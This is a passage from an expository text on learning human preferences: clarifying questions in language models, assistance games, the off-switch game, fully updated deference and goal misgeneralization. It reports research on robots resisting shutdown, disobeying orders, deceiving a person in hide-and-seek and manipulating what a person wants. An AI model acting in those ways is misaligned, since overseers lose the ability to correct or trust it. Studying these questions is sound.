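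3. It names the feature that the person probably neglected, for example with "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations.
4. It learns from the old and new demonstrations together, but gives each feature more weight in the set where the person was attending to it.

In simulation, this recovered the person's reward function with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about features at random. The researchers then tried it with 12 people and a real robot arm. Before giving new demonstrations, participants got no guidance, watched the robot do what it had learned so far, or heard which feature it was unsure about. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward function improved by 0.021 on average when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.018 and 0.016 in the other two cases.

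The explanation helped mainly because the robot used it to interpret the new demonstrations. Merker and colleagues found that without the special weighting in step 4, performance fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When they applied the weighting in all three cases, the differences were no longer significant. People who heard about one feature also became less consistent about the others. Likewise, if the cleaner asks an owner for a demonstration under the sofa, the owner may neglect the tables that evening, and the cleaner shouldn't conclude that tables don't matter.

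Participants found the three versions about equally demanding, and equal numbers preferred watching the robot and getting the explanation. They knew from the start that all four features mattered, so the study couldn't test whether the method distinguishes neglect from indifference. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether a feature matters at all. That would also help with the owner who never sweeps under the bed, because consistent neglect may vary as little from evening to evening as consistent care.

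### Leading a person to a telling choice

A robot can also learn from what a person does next if it helps create a situation where different goals call for different actions. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, call such a situation a *critical decision point*. For each goal, their robot predicts how likely the person is to take each action next. It then adds up how much these predictions differ between every pair of goals, and a large total indicates a critical decision point.

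In one example, a cook and a robot have fetched ingredients that would suit either a salad or a stew. Putting something in the pan would be wrong if the cook wants a salad, so the robot fetches the last shared ingredient instead. The cook then has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan, and the robot learns which dish the cook wants.

The robot chooses each move by looking four steps ahead. It favours moves that would be useful for many dishes and that lead to a choice by the cook that helps reveal the dish. In simulations, each of the 30 recipes took 18.7 steps on average without mistakes. This method added 0.7 steps, while three others added between 7 and 11. One of those three weighed expected information gain against progress towards the most likely dish. In a real-world trial, a robot using it fetched an onion for a smoothie. A move expected to provide information can still be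 unhelpful if the robot's guess about the dish is wrong.

The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, and the real-robot trials consisted of two meals with a researcher as the cook. Someone who puts kale in a bowl just to get it out of the way would mislead the robot.

The cleaner could do something similar by pulling out the sofa and leaving it there. The owner can push it back over the dust or sweep first. With the earlier numbers, an owner who wants a thorough job sweeps 95% of the time, and one who wants a presentable apartment sweeps 27% of the time. The test gives an average of 0.41 bits of information about what the owner wants and takes the owner very little effort.

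### When a test becomes manipulation

Ghose and colleagues also had a robot play hide-and-seek. The robot showed itself to make the hider flee towards a decision point, then moved out of sight so that the hider would feel safe and carry on to the planned hiding place. In trials with real robots, it caught the hider in 27 steps on average, 24 fewer than when it chased the hider directly. An owner who asks a robot to clean an apartment hasn't agreed to be tricked in this way, as players of hide-and-seek have.

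Arranging a situation becomes manipulation when it relies on deception or pressure, or when it changes what the person wants instead of revealing it. One check is whether the owner would still accept the test if the cleaner explained it. Telling the owner "I've left the sofa out in case you want the floor swept" passes this check, but hiding the broom to see how upset the owner gets fails it.

Putting people under pressure also makes their actions weaker evidence of what they want. If the cleaner pulls out the sofa a minute before guests arrive, almost any owner will push it back. In the cooking study, the robot used up the steps that many dishes share, so the cook, who wasn't allowed to wait, had to take a more specific one. This doesn't hurt a cook who has already chosen a dish, but an undecided cook might settle on one because of it, and the robot would then mistake a goal it had caused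 for one the cook already had.

Rewarding a machine for becoming certain makes this worse, because it can become certain by changing the person. A cleaner could persuade the owner that hidden dust is harmless, and the owner would then reliably choose the cover-up. One safeguard is to define the hypotheses by what the owner wanted before the conversation. Successful persuasion would then provide 0 bits of information, because both kinds of owner would make the same choice afterwards.

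### Building rival explanations from the same data

So far, the learner has had its competing hypotheses from the start, but it can also build them from data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) introduced DivDis, a method for cases where the labelled examples fit more than one rule.

Suppose an owner has marked photos of rooms as good or bad. All the good rooms have clear tables and clean floors, and all the bad ones have cluttered tables and dusty floors. Ordinary training produces one classifier, which may have learned about tables, floors or both, and nothing in its perfect score shows which. DivDis works in two stages:

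1. *Diversify.* Train several classifiers that all match the owner's labels but disagree as much as possible on a second set of photos, which has no labels. One may go by the tables and another by the floors.
2. *Disambiguate.* Ask the owner to label a few of the photos on which the classifiers disagree, such as a cluttered room with a spotless floor, and keep the classifier that matches.

The second stage needs few labels because each one can rule out several classifiers. If each photo splits the remaining classifiers in half, three correct labels are enough to choose among eight. In the paper's experiments, DivDis did much better than earlier methods on data that didn't determine which rule was right.

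The method can find a disagreement only if the classifiers label at least one of the unlabelled photos differently. If every photo shows a room at eye level, no classifier can learn to take account of mess under the sofa, and the owner never gets to label a photo that shows it. Two classifiers can also disagree about something the owner doesn't care about, such as the colour of the curtains.

A similar idea can show whether a request needs a clarifying question. *CLAIM* (2026) observes that different language models give similar answers to a clear request and quite different ones to a vague request, and it uses this divergence to choose questions that narrow down what the user meant. But models that learned from similar text may share an assumption. If they all took "clean" to mean tidy, their answers would agree and the cleaner would not ask.

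### Why language models rarely ask

The simplest test is a plain question, such as "do you mind dirt where nobody looks?" If the owner answers truthfully 95% of the time, the answer gives 0.71 bits of information, about as much as the best pair of pictures. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces the idea to design principles by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who proposed using dialogue to resolve the main uncertainties about a user's goals while weighing the drawbacks of asking. Later researchers ranked candidate questions for Stack Exchange posts by how informative the likely answers would be. Language models can now write such questions but often don't.

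Part of the problem is that models often don't ask for clarification even when they can recognize ambiguity. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often identify a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answer it when someone simply asks it. Giving them relevant documents made them even less likely to ask what the person meant.

Research assistants that search the web and write long reports behave similarly. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details such as the time period or technical terms from research questions and gave them to three such systems. Most often, the systems showed no sign of noticing the omission. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Their reports met the original need less well, but the citations supported the claims as well as before,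 so a well-sourced report could still miss what the person wanted to know.

Stating an assumption didn't reliably help. In three of four conditions, reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than reports from runs where the system detected no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the systems may have detected only the worst gaps, where any guess was likely to be wrong.

### Finding the task before doing it

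Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, tested whether models can find out what a user wants, separately from whether they can do it. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of acting step by step when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the user's intended task. The test works as follows:

1. The researchers take a fully specified task from online shopping, professional work or coding, such as buying a particular toy excavator.
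2. They add 14 similar tasks, which makes 15 candidates. A random guess would be right 6.7% of the time.
3. A language model plays the user. It starts with something vague, such as "I need something to keep him busy", and reveals more as the conversation goes on.
4. The model under test can talk to the user for up to 15 turns and decides when to start work. After each turn it ranks the candidates in a separate conversation, so that seeing the list doesn't influence its questions.
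5. The model succeeds if the intended task is at the top of its ranking when it commits.

| Intended tasks recovered after a vague request | Shopping | Professional work | Coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 14 models | 22% | 28% | 32% |
| Best model | 54% | 40% | 61% |

Lack of skill doesn't explain these results. On the shopping tasks, all 14 models scored between 81% and 88% when they had full instructions.

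Some models ended the conversation too soon. GPT-5.4 committed after one or two turns on average in all three areas, and in shopping the GPT-5.4 models ended about as uncertain as they began. Longer conversations weren't enough either. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, became much more certain over conversations that lasted six to nine turns, but it recovered only 16% of the shopping tasks. In about half of its conversations, it ended confident but wrong. Information gain calculated from a model's own beliefs measures how certain the model has become, which is useful only if it updates those beliefs correctly in response to the answers.

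People did better than the models in a smaller test, where fifty participants took the assistant's place for five products. They picked the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model and about 25% for the median one. Users in this test began with more concrete requests, so these figures aren't comparable with the 22–32% for vague requests. With so few sessions, the lead over the best model could be due to chance, and most models beat the people on one of the five products, dog treats.

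The median model's success rate rose from 25% to 49.5% when the models read the participants' conversations. So the models could often draw the right conclusion from good answers, but their own questions hadn't produced those answers.

Dai and colleagues found that training Qwen3.5-9B on the shopping tasks with reinforcement learning helped somewhat, raising its success rate from 15% to 24%. The share of conversations in which it ended up confident and wrong fell from 53% to 19%, while the share in which it was wrong but uncertain rose from 32% to 58%. This shift from confident to uncertain errors is an improvement because an assistant that registers its uncertainty has a reason to ask again.

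The main limitation is the simulated users. When real people replaced them, the success rate was nearly the same (41% compared with 42%), but these people already had a product in mind. Nobody checked the simulation of people who start with only a vague idea, which produced the 22–32% figure. The researchers also turned the models' reasoning off or set it as low as possible, and the models might ask much better questions with more reasoning.

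Newer models still ask few clarifying questions. In *AM-Bench*, Huang and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3 with four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). When the instructions had gaps, agents asked for clarification in 8.5–10.7% of runs with three of the harnesses and in 26.6% with the fourth. The choice of harness affected the rate more than the choice of model.

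Huang and colleagues also estimated how success rates would have changed if users had answered, by substituting the results of runs with full instructions. Success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. An agent that doesn't know what to produce has an obvious reason to ask, but one that doesn't know about a rule can finish the job without noticing that anything is missing.

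For a question to help, the model also has to use the answer. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that leading models did worse when users clarified, rejected or revised something during a conversation than in matched tasks with a single message. The model that does best on the first message also isn't necessarily the one that gains most from a conversation. *UserSWE* (2026) gave coding agents up to eight turns with a user. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks in the first turn, while GPT-6 Astra was last of the four leading agents through the third turn and first by the eighth. All four ended between 76% and 82%.

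*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) teaches a model which questions to ask. A "student" model makes breakfast for simulated people without knowing their preferences, and a "teacher" model that knows them suggests what to do at each step. When the two disagree, the student proposes a question that might have helped. The question becomes a training example only if adding it makes the student assign a higher probability to the teacher's action. If the teacher adds almonds to the cereal, for example, a question about toppings should pass this filter. For people who weren't in the training data, the trained model satisfied preferences at a rate 8.6% higher than the untrained one. The models are old, but the filter is sensible because it favors questions that change what the student does.

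### Answers that mislead

The calculations above assume that the learner knows how reliable an answer is, but reliability can depend on how the question is worded. Suppose the cleaner asks, "you want it clean everywhere, don't you?" An owner who wants a thorough job agrees 99% of the time, and one who only wants a presentable apartment agrees 60% of the time, out of politeness or embarrassment. The answer then provides an average of 0.21 bits of information instead of 0.71. A yes should raise the cleaner's belief that the owner wants a thorough job from 50% to 62%, but a cleaner that treats every answer as 95% reliable would raise it to 95%.

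*Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how clarifying questions affect people's use of language models, used questions that avoid this. GPT-5 drafted the candidates, and two researchers rated how well each one drew out a preference that could change the model's recommendation. Each question they selected offered two options, each with a benefit and a downside, and had no correct answer. The cleaner could ask whether the owner would rather have the floor under the furniture swept, which takes until evening, or have the place ready by lunch with the dust left there. The question also tells the owner what they would give up by having it swept.

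Sometimes the person has no preference until someone asks. An owner who has never thought about the back of the closet may say whatever comes to mind. If 40% of owners answer at random and the rest are 95% reliable, the plain question provides only 0.22 bits of information. Asking "are you sure?" may not reveal the problem, since people in Wu's experiment missed most of the secret swaps in their stated preferences. A better check is to ask again later with the options in a different order, or with pictures instead of words. If the answers conflict, the cleaner should treat them as weak evidence. If they agree, the owner may have formed a real preference while answering, which the cleaner can follow from then on.

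A long series of questions also tires people, and tired people choose less carefully. If an owner's β falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the information from the best pair of pictures drops from 0.70 bits to 0.08, and an owner who wants a thorough job picks the cover-up 40% of the time. A cleaner that still assumes a β of 0.5 would lower its belief in the thorough hypothesis from 50% to 11% after that one careless choice. It should therefore ask its most informative questions first, and repeat an early one now and then to check whether the owner is still paying attention.

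## Acting while the goal is still in doubt

A cleaner can't wait until every doubt about the owner has gone. If it gives the thorough hypothesis a probability p, the net values in the apartment table give each job an expected value:

- A thorough clean is worth 7 under both hypotheses, so its expected value is 7.
- A cover-up is worth 1 under the thorough hypothesis and 9 under the presentable one, so its expected value is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 9 = 9 − 8p.

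The two are equal when p is 0.25. Above that, the cleaner should do the thorough job, even at p = 0.3, when the owner probably wants only a presentable apartment. The threshold is so low because a cover-up loses 6 points if the owner wanted a thorough job, while an unnecessary thorough clean loses only 2.

### What an answer is worth

A perfect answer would let the cleaner choose the right job every time, for an average of 7p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 2p. The value of the answer is this average minus the average from the better of the two jobs chosen without it. That difference is 2(1 − p) when p is above the threshold and 6p when it is below.

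| Source of the belief | Belief in the thorough hypothesis | Best job without asking | Value of a perfect answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parents due in an hour, and the owner added nothing | 0.2% | Cover-up | 0.01 |
| Parents due in an hour | 10% | Cover-up | 0.6 |
| At the threshold | 25% | Either | 1.5 |
| No evidence | 50% | Thorough clean | 1 |
| One thorough demonstration | 78% | Thorough clean | 0.45 |
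| Two thorough demonstrations | 92% | Thorough clean | 0.15 |

An answer helps most when p is 25%, because that is where the cleaner is least sure what to do, even though it is least sure what the owner wants at 50%. If an interruption loses the owner half a point, the cleaner should ask when p is between about 8% and 75%, and otherwise act without asking.

Real answers are imperfect. The next table compares the information gain of each question in the apartment example with what the question adds to the expected value of the job, at even odds and with β = 0.5.

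| Question | Information gain, in bits | Value, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cover-up, or messy room? | 0.13 | 0 |
| Thorough clean, or cover-up? | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Clean underneath but untidy, or cover-up? | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| "Do you mind dirt where nobody looks?" | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The first question provides some information but doesn't help, because the cleaner would do a thorough job after either answer. The last two provide almost the same information, but the plain question is more useful. When shown the pictures, an owner who wants a thorough job picks the cover-up 12% of the time, which causes the cleaner to make the worse mistake. That happens only 5% of the time with the plain question.

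*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, an assistant that makes this calculation. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weights them based on the conversation. For each candidate question, REVOIR simulates the user's answer under each meaning, updates the weights and estimates how good the best response would then be. It asks the question only if the estimated improvement outweighs the effort of reading and answering it.

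On a set of ambiguous factual questions, two versions that aimed to reduce uncertainty instead were about as accurate as REVOIR with GPT-5.4-mini, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. On the breakfast-making test from *ADAPT*, REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of people it had no examples of. The model that Patel and colleagues trained to ask good questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

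More reasoning was not a substitute for REVOIR. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini above its low setting, the model asked for very few clarifications, apparently because it used the extra effort to compose a better answer. All the users in these tests were simulated. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it may undervalue a question that helps only by leading to a second one.

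### Starting with what both hypotheses favour

The cleaner can often begin before it decides. Both jobs include clearing and wiping the visible surfaces, which takes 1 point of time. The cleaner then has to decide whether to spend 2 more points on the hidden dirt, for a gain of 8 if the owner minds it. That is worthwhile when 8p is more than 2, which is the same 25% threshold. But by then the cleaner may know more. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the owner walks in and says whether the hidden dirt matters. If the owner is as likely to mind as not, starting with the tables gains 0.3 points on average and takes no extra time. The cleaner only has to avoid steps that are hard to undo, such as pushing crumbs into a gap it can't reach.

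The cleaner could also finish the cover-up and let the owner complain. Suppose a complaint takes half a point off the owner's score, the same as a question, and doing the rest of the job then takes off the remaining 2 points for time. An owner who wants a thorough job ends up with 6.5, and one who wants a presentable apartment gets 9 without saying anything. If the two are equally likely, the average is 7.75, which is higher than the 7.5 from asking first.

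This plan depends on the owner noticing the hidden dirt. If an owner who wants a thorough job notices it with probability d, the plan's average value is 5 + 2.75d, so asking is better unless d is above 0.91. An owner who sees only the surfaces will rarely notice, so the plan is worth little more than 5, compared with 7 for a thorough clean.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested this by letting simulated users correct wrong answers. With a small Llama model, REVOIR asked fewer questions than before, and the total of questions and corrections also fell. The total rose with every other method. These simulated users could tell when an answer had missed their meaning, unlike the person in the apartment example.

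### The assistance game

So far the owner has only answered. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the person as a player who also chooses what to do, in the model now known as the assistance game. It has these parts:

- There are two players, a person and a robot, each with their own possible actions.
- Both receive the same reward, which depends on the situation, their actions and a hidden parameter θ (theta). In the apartment, θ is whether the owner is thorough or presentable.
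- The person knows θ. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible value.
- In every round both players see the situation, act, and see what the other did. Each tries to make the total reward as large as possible, with later rewards counting for less.

The robot's objective is always to maximize the person's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns θ. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, but shouldn't start to want coffee itself.

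Such a robot will ask questions without being programmed to. A question that leads to a better job raises the robot's own reward by the amounts calculated above, so it asks when the gain outweighs the interruption. The person also has a reason to teach the robot. In an example from the paper, a person can make two office supplies in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot will then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If they were working alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But if they do that here, the robot will conclude that they prefer paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If they make one of each instead, they give up 0.04 points, but the robot can take this as a sign that they like both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50.

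This is why ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, is generally not the best way for the two to work together. But Milli and Dragan found that a robot that assumes it is being taught can do badly with people who aren't teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the robot can act optimally using only the present situation and its current belief about θ. A cleaning robot needn't remember every conversation with its owner, as long as it updated its belief correctly after each one. Finding the best plan from that belief is still very hard, except in small problems.

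### Why the robot lets itself be stopped

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) summarises the approach in three principles: the robot's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is uncertain at first what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) showed how these principles can give a robot a reason to accept being switched off. Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, giving the person a chance to stop it.

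Suppose the cleaner has only a dry broom and thinks there is a 10% chance that the owner has a dust allergy. Sweeping is worth −20 to an owner with the allergy and 7 to one without it.

- If the cleaner sweeps without asking, the expected value is 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 20 = 4.3.
- If it announces the plan and the owner stops it only when sweeping would be harmful, the expected value is 0.9 × 7 = 6.3.

Waiting gains 2 points because the owner's decision reflects information the cleaner lacks. The paper proves that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad.

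People make mistakes, however. If the owner gives the wrong response a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6.3 − 8.3e, so it beats sweeping at once only if e is below 24%. If the cleaner thought the allergy was only 1% likely, it would wait only if the owner was wrong less than 2.8% of the time. The more certain the robot is, the less human error it tolerates. This can be right, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But that depends on the car being correct about where to go.

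Designers can't fix this by making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In the paper's simulations, the extra uncertainty gave the robot more reason to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a world with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid 11 blocks long, 10 wide and 10 high. Only the person can see the plan of the house. They share a score, which rises by one point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block and falls by one for each mistake.

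A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, was almost no help. It had to learn what the person was building and what to do about it from the same noisy score. Early in training most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. AssistanceZero separates the two problems:

1. A neural network watches the game and predicts which type of block belongs in each position, with a probability for each type. It also predicts what the person will do next.
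2. A search procedure, adapted from the program AlphaZero that mastered chess and Go, uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions and estimate the reward from each.
3. The network learns from the results of the search, and also learns to predict the plan and the person's moves from completed games, where the true plan is known.

| With a simulated person | Share of the house finished | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
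| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No assistant | 71% | 200 | none |
| Basic PPO | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

Some of the help required little knowledge of the plan. When the person marked out the edge of a foundation, the assistant dug out the rest, which is useful for almost any house. It also learned from corrections: if it had built the walls too high and the person removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

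Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with real players, who built the same house several times under different conditions. The players needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

The result depends on the model of the person used to train the assistant. The researchers recorded only 18 building sessions by five people. Simulated people who pursued the reward almost perfectly built much faster than real people and were a poor guide to what real people did, while simulated people who only imitated the recordings built too slowly. The best model combined imitation with planning. In ten minutes it finished 75% of a house, compared with 80% for real people, and the researchers used it to train the assistant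 they tested with real players.

The method also assumes that the person has a complete, fixed plan, and that the training games contain similar plans and score every block against them. Few owners have such a plan for their apartment, and nobody has a large collection of homes labelled with exactly what each owner wanted.

### Assistance games in conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues sketched how to train a chatbot in the same way. The actions are messages, and the hidden parameter is a written description of what the user needs. One language model plays the user, and another reads the description and judges the outcome when the conversation ends. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score from the judge, so it would have less reason to deceive. It would also have a reason to ask questions, because its score depends on a need it can't see. The open-universe version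 by Ma and colleagues also allows for goals that change over time.

The choice of simulated user matters a great deal. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small assistant on conversations with different simulated users. As in Laidlaw and colleagues' sketch, the simulated user and the judges knew the user's aim and the assistant didn't. They then had 283 people compare the results.

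An assistant trained with a simulated user, a language model told to act like one, won 51% of comparisons with the same assistant before this training, which is no better than chance. An assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58%. The role-playing model was too cooperative and predictable, whereas real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed. In a separate benchmark test, a larger simulator gave better results only when it had been trained on real messages.

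### When the learner thinks it has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, a robot's reason to wait disappears as it becomes certain. That does no harm if it is certain of the truth. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that the approach fails when it is needed most, because a robot with the wrong hypotheses will stop deferring too:

1. A robot that is unsure of its goal seems to have a reason to let people switch it off, since they know something about the goal that it doesn't.
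2. But it has a better option, which is to avoid being switched off, learn all it can from people, and then pursue the goal it has inferred.
3. Once it can learn no more, it acts on the average of its remaining hypotheses, exactly as if someone had given it that average as a fixed goal.
4. A capable robot can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist being switched off now.

In the apartment example, if the cleaner doesn't account for the owner's allergy, then after two interruptions it still assigns a 99.95% probability to the owner wanting a thorough job. It therefore values a further answer at only 0.001 points and calculates that it would gain 7 points by ignoring the owner and sweeping.

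Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange about this between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell replied that a robot can become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers gave the true one a probability of zero, which they should never do. He argued that if the robot's list of possible goals omits the true one but includes one that differs by 0.1%, the person still gets at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve alone. He added that "keep observing" is itself an action, so unless the robot is sure the person would allow it, the robot should announce that plan too and let them say no.

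Yudkowsky answered that a robot stops investigating when more evidence isn't worth the effort, which can happen well before it is certain. He expected any learning rule that people can now write down to settle on an average goal far from what they value. A robot with a perfect rule wouldn't let people correct it either, though they wouldn't need to.

The disagreement is about whether a robot could end up with a wrong model of people that no evidence will change. Skalse and Abate give some support to Yudkowsky's worry, since they concluded that guaranteeing accurate inferences about real people may be prohibitively difficult. Russell's 0.1% is also optimistic, because leaving out the allergy turns a job worth 7 into one worth −20. However, Arbital's second step requires a robot that can prevent people from switching it off, and an owner can still unplug a cleaning robot.

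In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed cases in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey argued that obedience should rest on weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified module working correctly, instead of a whole set of beliefs about human values. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also builds the safeguard in directly, using a small set of reward functions that guarantee an agent accepts correction in a version of the off-switch game where each player may see only part of the situation.

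A less drastic remedy is to have the robot treat its own disobedience as a possible mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that takes orders from someone who sometimes gives bad ones. If the robot's model of the person is right, inferring what they want works at least as well on average as following every order. The robot obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the good orders.

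If a robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, however, the robot disobeys too often, and people can be better off with one that simply obeys. Including extra features that don't matter is safer because it makes the robot more obedient, and in simulations such a robot still did better than a blindly obedient one.

Milli and colleagues also found a sign that a robot's list of possible goals is incomplete. A robot that always adopts the goal that best explains its orders should follow nearly every first order, because some goal on its list will usually make that order the best action. If it disobeys from the start, its list is probably missing something, and it should go back to obeying. A robot with only the thorough and presentable hypotheses would disobey "Stop sweeping", for example, because neither makes stopping the best action.

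### Guarding against the worst plausible goal

A robot that maximises expected value and can learn nothing more acts on the average of its hypotheses, however uncertain it is. A more cautious rule, *maximin*, picks the action whose worst possible result is least bad, as Alice's robot did when it avoided the lava. Another cautious rule, *minimax regret*, picks the action with the smallest worst-case shortfall, measured against the best action for whichever goal the person turns out to have.

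With only the thorough and presentable hypotheses, both rules choose the thorough clean. Its worst value is 7, compared with 1 for the cover-up, and its largest shortfall is 2, compared with 6. Neither rule uses p, so the cleaner would still move the sofa an hour before a party, when the owner almost certainly only wants the place to look tidy.

Now suppose the cleaner adds the allergy to its list with a probability of 1% and divides the remaining 99% equally among the other entries. It has only the dry broom. A cover-up raises less dust than sweeping and is worth −5 to an owner with the allergy.

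| | Thorough clean | Cover-up | Nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If thorough | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| If presentable | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| If allergic | −20 | −5 | 0 |
| Expected value | **6.7** | 4.9 | 0 |
| Worst value | −20 | −5 | **0** |
| Largest shortfall | 20 | **6** | 9 |

Expected value now selects the thorough clean, maximin selects doing nothing, and minimax regret selects the cover-up. An unlikely hypothesis has changed what the two cautious rules select, and it would have done so at any probability above zero. If the list of possible goals is long enough, almost any action will look terrible under at least one of them, so a cleaner that follows maximin will never clean.

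Designers could limit the rule to hypotheses above some probability, such as 5%. The cleaner would then do a thorough job if the probability of the allergy were 4% and nothing if it were 6%. Any cut-off produces a jump like this, and the right place for it depends on how bad the harm would be, which is already part of an expected-value calculation. With these numbers, the thorough clean no longer has the highest expected value once the allergy's probability passes about 12%.

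A cleaner that can ask doesn't need a special rule to be careful. A truthful answer to "does dust make you ill?" is worth 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 points, so even at 1% the question is worth asking if it loses the owner less than 0.2 points. Russell made a similar point in the exchange with Yudkowsky. He said that a robot that can still learn will act cautiously and ask permission, and that it would simply maximise the average only if it had no way to learn more.

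The case for a cautious rule is strongest when nobody is there to ask, the harm would be permanent and the cleaner has little reason to trust its probability estimates. If the owner is away and the cleaner finds an unlabelled box of papers beside the bin, leaving the box there makes the room slightly less tidy. Throwing it out could destroy something irreplaceable, and if the cleaner puts the chance of that at 1%, its estimate might easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

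## Checking whether the learner has the intended goal

Once the cleaner has finished learning, the owner has the reverse problem of inferring the cleaner's goal from its behaviour. Suppose the owner wants a thorough job and thinks the trained cleaner is equally likely to have that goal or to aim only for a presentable apartment. In a furnished home, a cleaner with either goal does the job that fits its goal 95% of the time and the other job 5% of the time. A bare studio has nowhere to hide dirt, so a cleaner with either goal has to remove it.

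| Where the owner tests it | What the owner checks | Passes if thorough | Passes if presentable | Belief that it is thorough, after one pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare studio | Everything | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Furnished apartment | Visible surfaces | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Furnished apartment | Under the sofa too | 95% | 5% | 95% |

A thousand perfect results in the studio would leave the two possible goals equally likely, because the cleaning robot would act the same way there under either one. In the furnished apartment the goals call for different actions, but an owner who checks only the surfaces can't tell which goal the robot followed.

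### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration that success on familiar cases can mislead comes from a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, where a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and none for anything else. A program keeps generating new levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

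During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agents became good at getting there. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the enemies and ran to the end, but they generally ignored the coin.

This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. It differs from the case of the robot arm that flipped a brick, where the reward was wrong and the arm scored well on it. CoinRun's reward was what the designers intended, but the agents scored badly on it once the coin had moved. In training, going right had always led to the coin, and going right seems to have been easier to learn than getting the coin.

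The goal "go to the end wall" also fitted the training levels. To test that explanation, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so "go right" describes its behaviour better.

Sometimes it isn't clear that the agent is wrong. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. A designer could have wanted the agent to seek yellow things or to seek lines, and the training mazes were consistent with both goals.

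Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents miss it much less often, and doing so in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. But the amount of variety an agent needs differs between tasks. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where the agent had to find cheese, it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across a fairly large area.

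### Training where the wrong goal does most harm

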